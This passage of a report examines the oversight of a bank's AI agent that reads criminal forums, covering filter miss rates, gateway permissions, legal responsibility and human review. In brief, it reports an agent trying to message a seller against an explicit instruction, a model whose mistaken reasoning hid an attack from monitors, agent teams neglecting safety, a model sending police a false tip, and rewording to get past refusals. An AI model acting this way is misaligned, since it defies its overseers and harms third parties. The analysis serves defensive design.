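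Model providers train their models to refuse some requests. This limit might have stopped the bank's agent from repairing the thief's script, but it may also stop the agent from summarising a post about malware, which is ordinary work for a defender. DarkBot's team removed refusals from some of its models for this reason. An operator who does the same gets an agent that is more useful for reading posts, but the operator then depends more heavily on every other limit. The bank should keep the refusals and have the agent pass any post it refuses to handle to the analyst, which takes a few minutes a day at worst.

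All of these checks should examine what the agent does and ignore its reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues recount an earlier incident involving Mythos 5 in which Anthropic's monitoring would probably have missed the attack, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look legitimate. A checker that reads "the seller is probably part of a test" may be misled as easily as the agent was. Its decision is simpler if it sees only the message to the seller.

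### What two filters catch together

Operators often put one filter behind another, expecting the second to catch what the first misses. DarkBot's check on incoming replies missed 7.2% of jailbreaks, and its filter on outgoing messages missed 14.4% of harmful questions written in slang. How many bad cases get past both depends on how often the second filter fails on the cases that the first has already missed:

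share that passes both = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

If the filters fail independently, the second misses 14.4% of what reaches it, and the combined miss rate is 0.072 × 0.144 = 0.0104, or 1.04%. If the second filter fails on every case the first missed, the combined miss rate is 7.2%, the same as with the first filter alone.

| How the failures relate | Share that passes both | Out of 10,000 bad cases |
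|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.04% | 104 |
| The second misses half of what the first missed | 3.6% | 360 |
| The second misses everything the first missed | 7.2% | 720 |

Bossi and colleagues give a figure of 1.04%, assuming that the failures are independent and that both rates apply to the same kind of input. Neither assumption is safe. The rates come from two different collections, one of jailbreaks and one of harmful questions, so nobody has measured both filters on the same cases. DarkBot's classifying agents also all run on Qwen3-32B, and wording that confuses the model in one place could confuse it in another. However, one filter checks incoming replies and the other checks outgoing questions, which should make their failures less alike. The true figure is probably between 1.04% and what it would be if the filters always failed together.

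Even 1.04% is too high if an attacker can keep trying. With 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes both filters is 1 − 0.9896¹⁰⁰, or about 65%. Real attempts would not be independent, and an attacker who learned from each failure could do better. Using unrelated models for the two filters and testing both on the same set of attacks, written for that purpose, would help. A gateway that refuses all replies avoids the problem because it doesn't have to tell good replies from bad ones.

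### Dividing the work among several agents

The bank could also divide the job among several agents, with one to read, another to check for strangers' data and a third to write the report. Each agent may then rely on the others to notice a problem, so this arrangement may be less safe than it looks.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine on the same tasks. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a cost goal that was incompatible with it. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, than for programs the same model built alone. The gap was about 35 points for two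 other models and five points or less for the remaining two.

The agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished program was safe. When they noticed a problem outside their own part, they often ignored it or treated it as someone else's responsibility. Giving them a group chat or having them review one another's work did not reliably fix this. The most effective remedy was to write down the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change any agent's work.

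All the models came from Anthropic, and the tasks were designed to set safety against another goal. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five on a different task, so a team's behavior on one task can't be used to predict its behavior on another. But the bank's search has a similar conflict, between finding out as much as possible and leaving strangers' data alone. A reading agent might copy a stranger's details into its notes, assuming that the checking agent will remove them.

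Dividing the work also has advantages. DarkBot's eleven agents recovered more attack techniques than a single agent did, though the test measured how much they found, not how safely they worked. Bossi and colleagues also separate the check for relevance from the check for manipulation, because a reply can be both relevant and manipulative, and an agent that judges both together may overlook the manipulation. An operator with several agents should put one in charge of the rules as a whole and let it stop the others. The bank can avoid the problem because its task is small enough for one agent.

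### The bank agent's permissions

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The bank applies the same principle to its search and relies on the model's judgement only for what a fixed rule cannot cover.

| Action | Permission | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Read boards and threads on the listed forum | Yes, up to 60 pages an hour | Gateway |
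| Search the forum | Yes, but not for the bank's name | Gateway |
| Open profiles and posting histories | Only the seller's | Gateway |
| Visit another site | No, but it may propose one to the analyst | Gateway |
| Reply, register or submit any other form | No | Gateway |
| Read or send private messages | No; the analyst checks the inbox | Gateway |
| Download files or view images | No; file links go to the matching program | Gateway |
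| Pay | No | The agent has no funds |
| Phone the analyst on duty | Yes, on one fixed number | Gateway |
| Continue after ten hours or five refused requests | No | Gateway |
| Stay in a discussion on a forbidden subject | No | Topic check, which may fail |

The bank's engineers need two days to build the gateway, and the analyst reads the seller's thread by hand in the meantime. On the agent's first night back, the gateway blocks a one-line reply that asks the seller whether the records are still available. The analyst's sentence was in the model's context when the model wrote that reply.

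## Who is responsible and who oversees

If the gateway had let that reply through, the seller would have received a message that the police had asked the bank not to send. Nobody at the bank wrote the message, and the analyst had expressly forbidden it. But several people and organisations could have stopped it, so responsibility for it depends on what each of them could see and do at the time.

### What each party can see and stop

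The bank is the obvious candidate for responsibility because it built the agent and set its goal. The bank's analyst reads the log and can end a session. Another bank might instead buy the search from a security firm, which would then be the operator. That bank would be a client and would see only the reports it pays for.

If the model runs on its provider's computers, the provider can see whatever passes through it, but doesn't know what the bank has agreed with the police. The data protection officer, whom the GDPR requires many organisations to appoint, checks how the bank handles personal data. The bank is not allowed to tell this officer what to conclude or dismiss them for doing the job, but the officer can only advise the bank, not forbid anything. In a university project, an ethics board would also review the work, as would a journal or conference if the researchers wanted to publish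 it.

| Party | What it can see | What it can stop | What it may be liable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst or researcher | Goal, log and reports | A session or a message | Crimes they intend, and breaches of their employer's rules |
| Operator | Everything the agent logs | The whole project | Data protection fines, negligence, sanctions penalties, crimes its staff intend |
| Client | The reports it buys | The contract | Crimes it orders, and data protection duties if it decides the purpose |
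| Model provider | Prompts and outputs, if it runs the model | The account and some requests | Its own breaches of contract or data protection law, rarely a customer's crime |
| Ethics board | The plan | The start of the research | Rarely anything; the university answers for it |
| Data protection officer | Plans and records involving personal data | Nothing directly | Normally nothing personally |
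| Publisher | The finished paper | Publication | What it prints |
| Police | What the bank reports and what they find themselves | The criminals, and an operator that breaks the law | Their own unlawful deception |

Independent oversight mostly happens before or after the agent runs. An ethics board reviews the plan before the agent has done anything, and a publisher sees the paper when it is too late to change what happened. While the agent is running, only the operator and the model provider can watch it, and both have an interest in letting it continue.

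The operator has the most to lose. Thomas and colleagues note that fines under the GDPR can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A bank with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €80 million.

### When nobody ordered the act

Suppose the bank had built no gateway and the agent had repaired the thief's script. Under American law, a helper is guilty only if the helper intended the crime, and nobody at the bank did. A court cannot convict the agent because it is not a legal person. A company can be convicted for its employees' crimes, but here no employee had the criminal intent needed to convict the bank.

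In a similar case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July 2026. The model's job was to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A spam filter caught the tip before detectives saw it, Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, almost twelve weeks later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Knowingly sending the police a false tip is a crime in many places, but apparently no person knew about this one when the model sent it.

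The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of problem a "responsibility gap" in 2004. In his view, people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. The makers and users of a learning machine cannot fully do either, so it would be unfair to blame them for everything it does.

This argument sets the standard for foresight too high, because people are responsible for the kinds of harm they could have expected, even if the particular case surprises them. Nobody could have foreseen a tip about a homicide, but anyone who tells a model to perform tasks on random live pages can foresee that it will fill in forms that strangers read. The bank has less excuse now, because its own log contains a reply that the agent was instructed not to write.

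Much of the law doesn't depend on intention. A bank can owe a data protection fine, compensation for negligence or a civil sanctions penalty without having meant any harm. People can't be convicted of a crime that requires intention if they didn't have it, but the same is true when a human causes harm by accident. An operator can't gain a further defence by switching off the log, because American courts treat people who strongly suspect a fact and deliberately avoid confirming it as if they knew it.

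Lepora and Goodin's formula for blame works less well here than the law does. It multiplies the other factors by the helper's responsibility, which depends partly on what the helper knew, so an operator who never checked would get a score near zero. To be useful for AI agents, the formula has to count what the operator should have known. The bank could have learned this from an afternoon's test on a copied forum.

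A more common difficulty is that several parties share responsibility. Anthropic attributes the accidental internet access in its outside partner's tests to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Either could have prevented the access by testing the connection. When a bank hires a security firm that uses a provider's model, each of the three companies can assume that another has checked the limits. Their contracts should state who tests each limit and how often.

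People harmed by an agent may still struggle to get compensation from the company that made the model. New EU rules on defective products cover software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026, and the victim does not have to prove fault. But the rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, so a customer who has lost savings to a fraudster would not normally be able to claim under them.

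### University review and commercial collection

Thomas and colleagues support ethics boards because researchers are biased when they judge their own work. Some boards handle computing research well. Cambridge's includes specialists and aims to answer simple cases within five working days. Others still treat every project like a medical trial and can add months of delay without offering useful advice.

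Approval also protects the researcher. According to Thomas and colleagues, it may help to show that the researcher had no criminal intent, and it may transfer legal risk to the university or secure its legal help. Because the university may have to defend what an agent does, the board has another reason to ask exactly what the agent can do.

Even five days is too slow for an agent that finds an unknown file overnight. A board could instead approve a table of permissions like the bank's and require a report whenever the software blocks something. The board would then judge the kinds of action the agent can take, which are known in advance, rather than a plan the agent will rewrite.

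Companies usually have no ethics board. DarkBot's team had to defend its plans at a hearing, but a company could run the same software without one. The bank's lawyers, auditors and data protection officer are there to protect the bank and people's data, and none of them is responsible for representing an innocent forum member the agent might lie to.

Researchers can also use data that a company has already collected for commercial purposes. Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah (2025), in *Send to which account?*, studied a company's past conversations with scammers, using a message database obtained under a confidentiality agreement. The paper describes the company as working within US law and industry best practice and sharing its findings with financial institutions and the authorities, but does not mention an ethics board.

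Companies can fairly object that they have customers to protect and cannot wait a month for permission. That is a good reason to let them act first in an emergency, such as the planned fraud against 60 people, but not when they are building a persona, which takes days anyway. A bank could ask one outsider, perhaps a criminologist, to review plans for personas and give that person the power to stop them.

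### What security conferences require

University researchers face another check when they try to publish. *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, draws on 99 calls for papers from the four leading security conferences and interviews with 20 researchers. USENIX Security first mentioned research ethics in its call in 2013. In 2022, it and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy set up ethics committees after a dispute about a University of Minnesota paper. Researchers there had submitted flawed code to the Linux project without asking, which is close to what Mythos 5 later did in the British test.

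The rules change from year to year. For its 2026 conference, USENIX required every paper to discuss ethics in a separate appendix and rejected any paper that lacked one without reading it. The USENIX announcement also required authors to attest that they believed their research and planned next steps were ethical. In its call for 2027, USENIX makes the appendix optional but strongly encourages it. USENIX still asks reviewers to judge the ethics of every paper and may reject a paper on ethical grounds. It expects most papers to need little ethical analysis and wants to reserve detailed analysis for new or substantial risks.

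The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy still requires an ethics statement for 2027. Authors who interact with other people's live systems should explain how they limited harm, including wasted staff time and upset or confused users. Researchers whose agent passes as human on a forum would need to explain this convincingly. Reviewers can refer a paper to the ethics committee, which can recommend rejection.

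Relaxing the rule may do less damage than it seems. Hantke and colleagues report that compulsory ethics sections surprised many authors in 2025, and that more than 20% of papers in the first round failed, mainly because they had no such section. Several interviewees feared that too much regulation would lead people to have a language model write the section. Thoughtful sections from the few teams that deceive people are more useful than routine ones from every team, but those few teams now have to recognise for themselves that their work is unusual.

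When a conference rejects a paper on ethical grounds, it can discourage other teams from doing similar research, but the deception has already happened. Hantke and colleagues discuss proposals for researchers to register studies in advance and for institutions to share ethics boards. Shared boards would also help in the many countries that have no ethics boards. However, conference rules and shared academic boards would not apply to a company that never publishes its research.

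### Rules of engagement and records

For companies, the closest substitute is the Department of Justice guidance. It recommends writing rules of engagement that cover access to forums, personas and conduct that could be criminal, and having lawyers check them. Writing the rules beforehand discourages rash decisions and may help if the company later faces legal action. The Department also recommends communicating with criminals from well-secured systems that are not connected to the company's network.

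An agent may misread a rule and act on the mistake for hours, whereas staff can ask what the rule means. Each rule for an agent therefore needs both a written explanation for people and a limit in the software. Where software cannot enforce a rule, the rules should specify who checks that the agent follows it.

The records the Department recommends can show that someone was doing legitimate work for the company and wasn't a "rogue employee". A bank needs the same evidence to show whether its agent was doing legitimate work or had gone rogue. It should keep dated records of the agent's instructions, permissions and model version for each night, because a rule written after the event is weak evidence of what the agent was allowed to do at the time.

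The record of the blocked reply shows that the agent tried to contact the seller, and that the bank had forbidden such contact and prevented it. Records can also be used against an operator. If the log showed twenty blocked replies over a month and no response from the bank, a regulator could treat it as evidence of negligence.

The Department advises collectors to get to know local investigators beforehand, but the bank first called the police on the fourth night, when it already had a fraud to stop. Calling earlier would have been better. However, knowing an officer does not give the bank permission, and it remains liable for what its agent does.

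### What a model provider can add

Large model providers publish usage policies that forbid activities such as fraud, hacking without permission and impersonating real people. Some also require customers to tell people when they are talking to an AI. These policies are part of the contract, so the provider can close the account of a customer who breaks them, but the breach is not a crime in itself.

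A provider's automated checks could easily flag the bank's agent as a fraudster, because it reads about fraud all night. The bank should describe the project to the provider beforehand and get written confirmation of what its policy allows. Otherwise the provider might suspend the account at a critical time, such as the night the agent finds a list of victims.

When an operator runs its own model, no outsider can notice misuse and cut off access. DarkBot ran its agents on its own machines and removed some models' refusals, so nobody outside the project could intervene. A licence can forbid certain uses of a downloadable model, but the developer cannot see how the model is used on someone else's computer. Using a provider's model does not guarantee effective oversight either, since LURE reworded requests that GPT-4 refused.

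Oversight also conflicts with privacy. The provider can supervise the agent only by receiving what the agent reads, which may include strangers' posts and stolen data. The bank's gateway is a reasonable compromise because it removes account numbers but leaves the agent's actions visible. A bank that runs its own model could give its internal auditors a live copy of the log and the power to stop the agent.

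### A person who checks every message

Many operators would address these concerns by having a person approve everything the agent writes. The scambaiting system that Siadati and colleagues studied worked this way. Over about five months, a model based on ChatGPT wrote emails in the names of ten invented victims to try to learn which bank accounts scammers were using. It emailed 2,638 addresses and exchanged 18,797 messages with the scammers. Just under half of them replied, and 466 (17.7% of everyone emailed) gave account details.

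A person had to review each message before it went out. For 120 days, reviewers did not edit the drafts. For another 34 days, they could edit them, and they sent 1,905 of 2,760 (69%) unchanged. Other figures in the paper conflict with that percentage. The acceptance rate was 51.5% in successful conversations and 33.2% in unsuccessful ones, both below 69%. A breakdown of the edits by size leaves only about 42% of drafts unchanged.

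Neither percentage shows whether the checking made the system safer. Siadati and colleagues used the acceptance rate to measure the quality of the drafts and do not report how many drafts reviewers rejected as harmful. Reviewers could have accepted 70% of the drafts whether they read them carefully or not at all.

Editing did not noticeably raise the success rate either. Scammers gave account details in 17.8% of approaches without editing and 17.3% with it. They gave them sooner when reviewers could edit, after an average of 3.8 days instead of 8.9. Part of that difference may be because the period with editing was shorter, which left less time for slow cases to finish.

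An attentive reviewer can catch a problem in a single draft, such as a real person's name or a request to commit a new crime. Help to a criminal that builds up over several messages is harder to notice because each draft looks harmless. Conversations in which the scammer answered averaged 13 messages, and scammers' messages were four times as long as the system's, so reading the thread takes much longer than reading the draft.

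Checking drafts also does little to show whether the agent is writing to the right person. Reviewers could not edit the opening messages, which went to people who had not yet written to the system. The company took its addresses from spam traps and other scambaiting projects. This is good evidence that scammers had used the addresses, but some scammers send mail from accounts stolen from innocent people.

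During the editing period, reviewers handled about 81 drafts a day. At a minute each, this takes less than an hour and a half. An operator with a hundred times as many drafts would need 135 hours of checking a day, or 17 full-time reviewers. Three people could do it at ten seconds a draft, but that is not enough time to open the thread, and they would take the blame for mistakes they had no time to find.

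Operators can measure how many violations their reviewers catch by mixing in test drafts that break a rule. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of the test drafts, and 1% of 8,100 real drafts a day are harmful. At the same catch rate, about 16 harmful messages would still go out every day. Checking every message therefore suits a bank that writes to one seller, but a large operation has to rely more on limiting whom the agent may contact and what it may offer, with reviewers reading whole conversations in the riskiest cases.

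### Police authority to deceive

Police, unlike banks, can get authority to deceive people. In Britain, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 governs covert human intelligence sources, people who form or maintain a relationship to obtain information secretly. A senior officer may authorise the use of a source only if it is necessary, for example to prevent crime, and proportionate. One officer deals with the source from day to day, another oversees the arrangement, and an independent commissioner inspects how police use the power. Since 2021, an authorisation can also cover crimes that the source commits.

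Not every lie by a private operator is illegal, because British law has no general ban on using a false name. But a private operator has no authorisation to protect it if its persona breaks the law, and no commissioner inspects its work. If British police asked a bank's analyst to keep writing to a seller, the analyst could become their covert source and would need authorisation. The police avoid that problem if they tell the bank to stop writing.

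The Act refers to a "person", which an AI agent is not. The sensible reading is that the officer who runs the agent is the source, because otherwise police could avoid the safeguards by using software to talk to people. The proportionality requirement would still be hard to apply if one officer ran an agent that formed 500 relationships at once.

Formal authority doesn't guarantee restraint either. British undercover officers spied on political groups for decades, and some had sexual relationships with the people they were watching. A public inquiry into their conduct began in 2015.

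The best-known private operation of this kind is Sweetie, which the Dutch charity Terre des Hommes ran in 2013. Sweetie was a computer-generated image of a ten-year-old Filipino girl, and people typed her messages. In about ten weeks, the charity identified 1,000 men from 71 countries who had offered to pay for webcam sex. It gave their details to Interpol. Europol responded that such investigations should be left to the police. The charity later developed Sweetie 2.0, a chatbot that could hold the conversations itself.

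Sweetie is a strong case for private deception because the men were offering to pay for the abuse of a child, and no real child was at risk in the conversations. An Australian court convicted one of the men in 2014. But a charity cannot arrest anyone, and approaching a child who does not exist is a crime only in some countries. The Netherlands changed its law in 2019 to cover the grooming of virtual children. A chatbot that collects thousands of names also achieves little if the police have no time to investigate them.

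American police have begun to use AI personas under looser rules. The FBI follows the Attorney General's guidelines on undercover work, but no national law like the British one governs local departments. 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* reported in April 2025 that departments near the Mexican border were paying the company Massive Blue for Overwatch, whose personas talk to suspected traffickers but also to "college protesters" and "radicalized" activists. As of summer 2024, Overwatch had not led to any known arrests.

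Liberty Nation, an opinion site that quotes Wired's account, describes a $360,000 contract with Pinal County, Arizona, for up to 50 personas, or at least $7,200 each. The money came from an anti-human-trafficking grant, although the personas included a protester and a recruiter for protests. According to Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots*, the system scans open channels for potential suspects before it adopts a persona, so software may help choose whom the police deceive. Because protesting is legal, a persona that befriends protesters would be hard to justify under the British necessity test without evidence of a crime.

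Such products have since spread. KUAR's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (2026) describes a company that offers them to police departments across the country.

In some police operations that involve AI, an officer still writes the messages. Cole (2026), in *Cops Used AI Generated Photos of a Child*, reported on the arrest of a school maintenance worker who thought he was going to meet a 15-year-old boy. An AI system generated the boy's picture, but an officer in Livonia, Michigan, wrote the messages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Livonia Police Used AI-Generated Teen Photo, Clearview AI and Flock in Sting* (2026). The police allege that the man wrote first and showed sexual interest after the officer gave the boy's age. Here the suspect's own conduct singled him out, and one officer can testify about everything the persona said, whereas an AI agent cannot give evidence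 under oath about why it chose its words.

### Who signs off at the bank

The bank can now name a person for each decision. Steps that affect strangers or cannot be undone need more than one person's judgement, while urgent steps that protect people need only the analyst on duty.

| Step | Who signs off | Who else has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Set the goal and the list of sites | Head of security | Legal department |
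| Change a permission in the gateway | Head of security and a lawyer | Data protection officer |
| Check a sample with the matching program | Head of security, once for the program | Data protection officer, who advises beforehand |
| Read the rows that matched | Analyst, with a written reason | Data protection officer |
| Write to anyone on the forum | Head of security and a lawyer, after asking the police | Outside reviewer |
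| Buy anything | Nobody at the bank | Police, who receive the offer |
| Delay transfers and warn possible victims | Analyst on duty | Police and head of security, immediately |
| Switch to another model | Head of security, after engineers repeat the tests | Analyst |
| Publish a report | Head of security and a lawyer | Police |

Approval is a weak safeguard if the person giving it has no time to read or no power to refuse. The lawyer who approves a message therefore needs to see the whole thread. Everyone with an assigned role needs a deputy, because the agent also works at night.

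The head of security is responsible for anything the agent's permissions allow it to do, even if nobody ordered it. If the reply had got through a badly tested gateway, the head of security would have had to explain the missing test. The analyst would have been much less accountable, having forbidden the reply and reported the offer to the police.

The police officer then asks who approved the bank's earlier message asking the seller where the records came from. The bank has the message and knows when it was sent, but has no record of approval because the analyst decided alone to send it.
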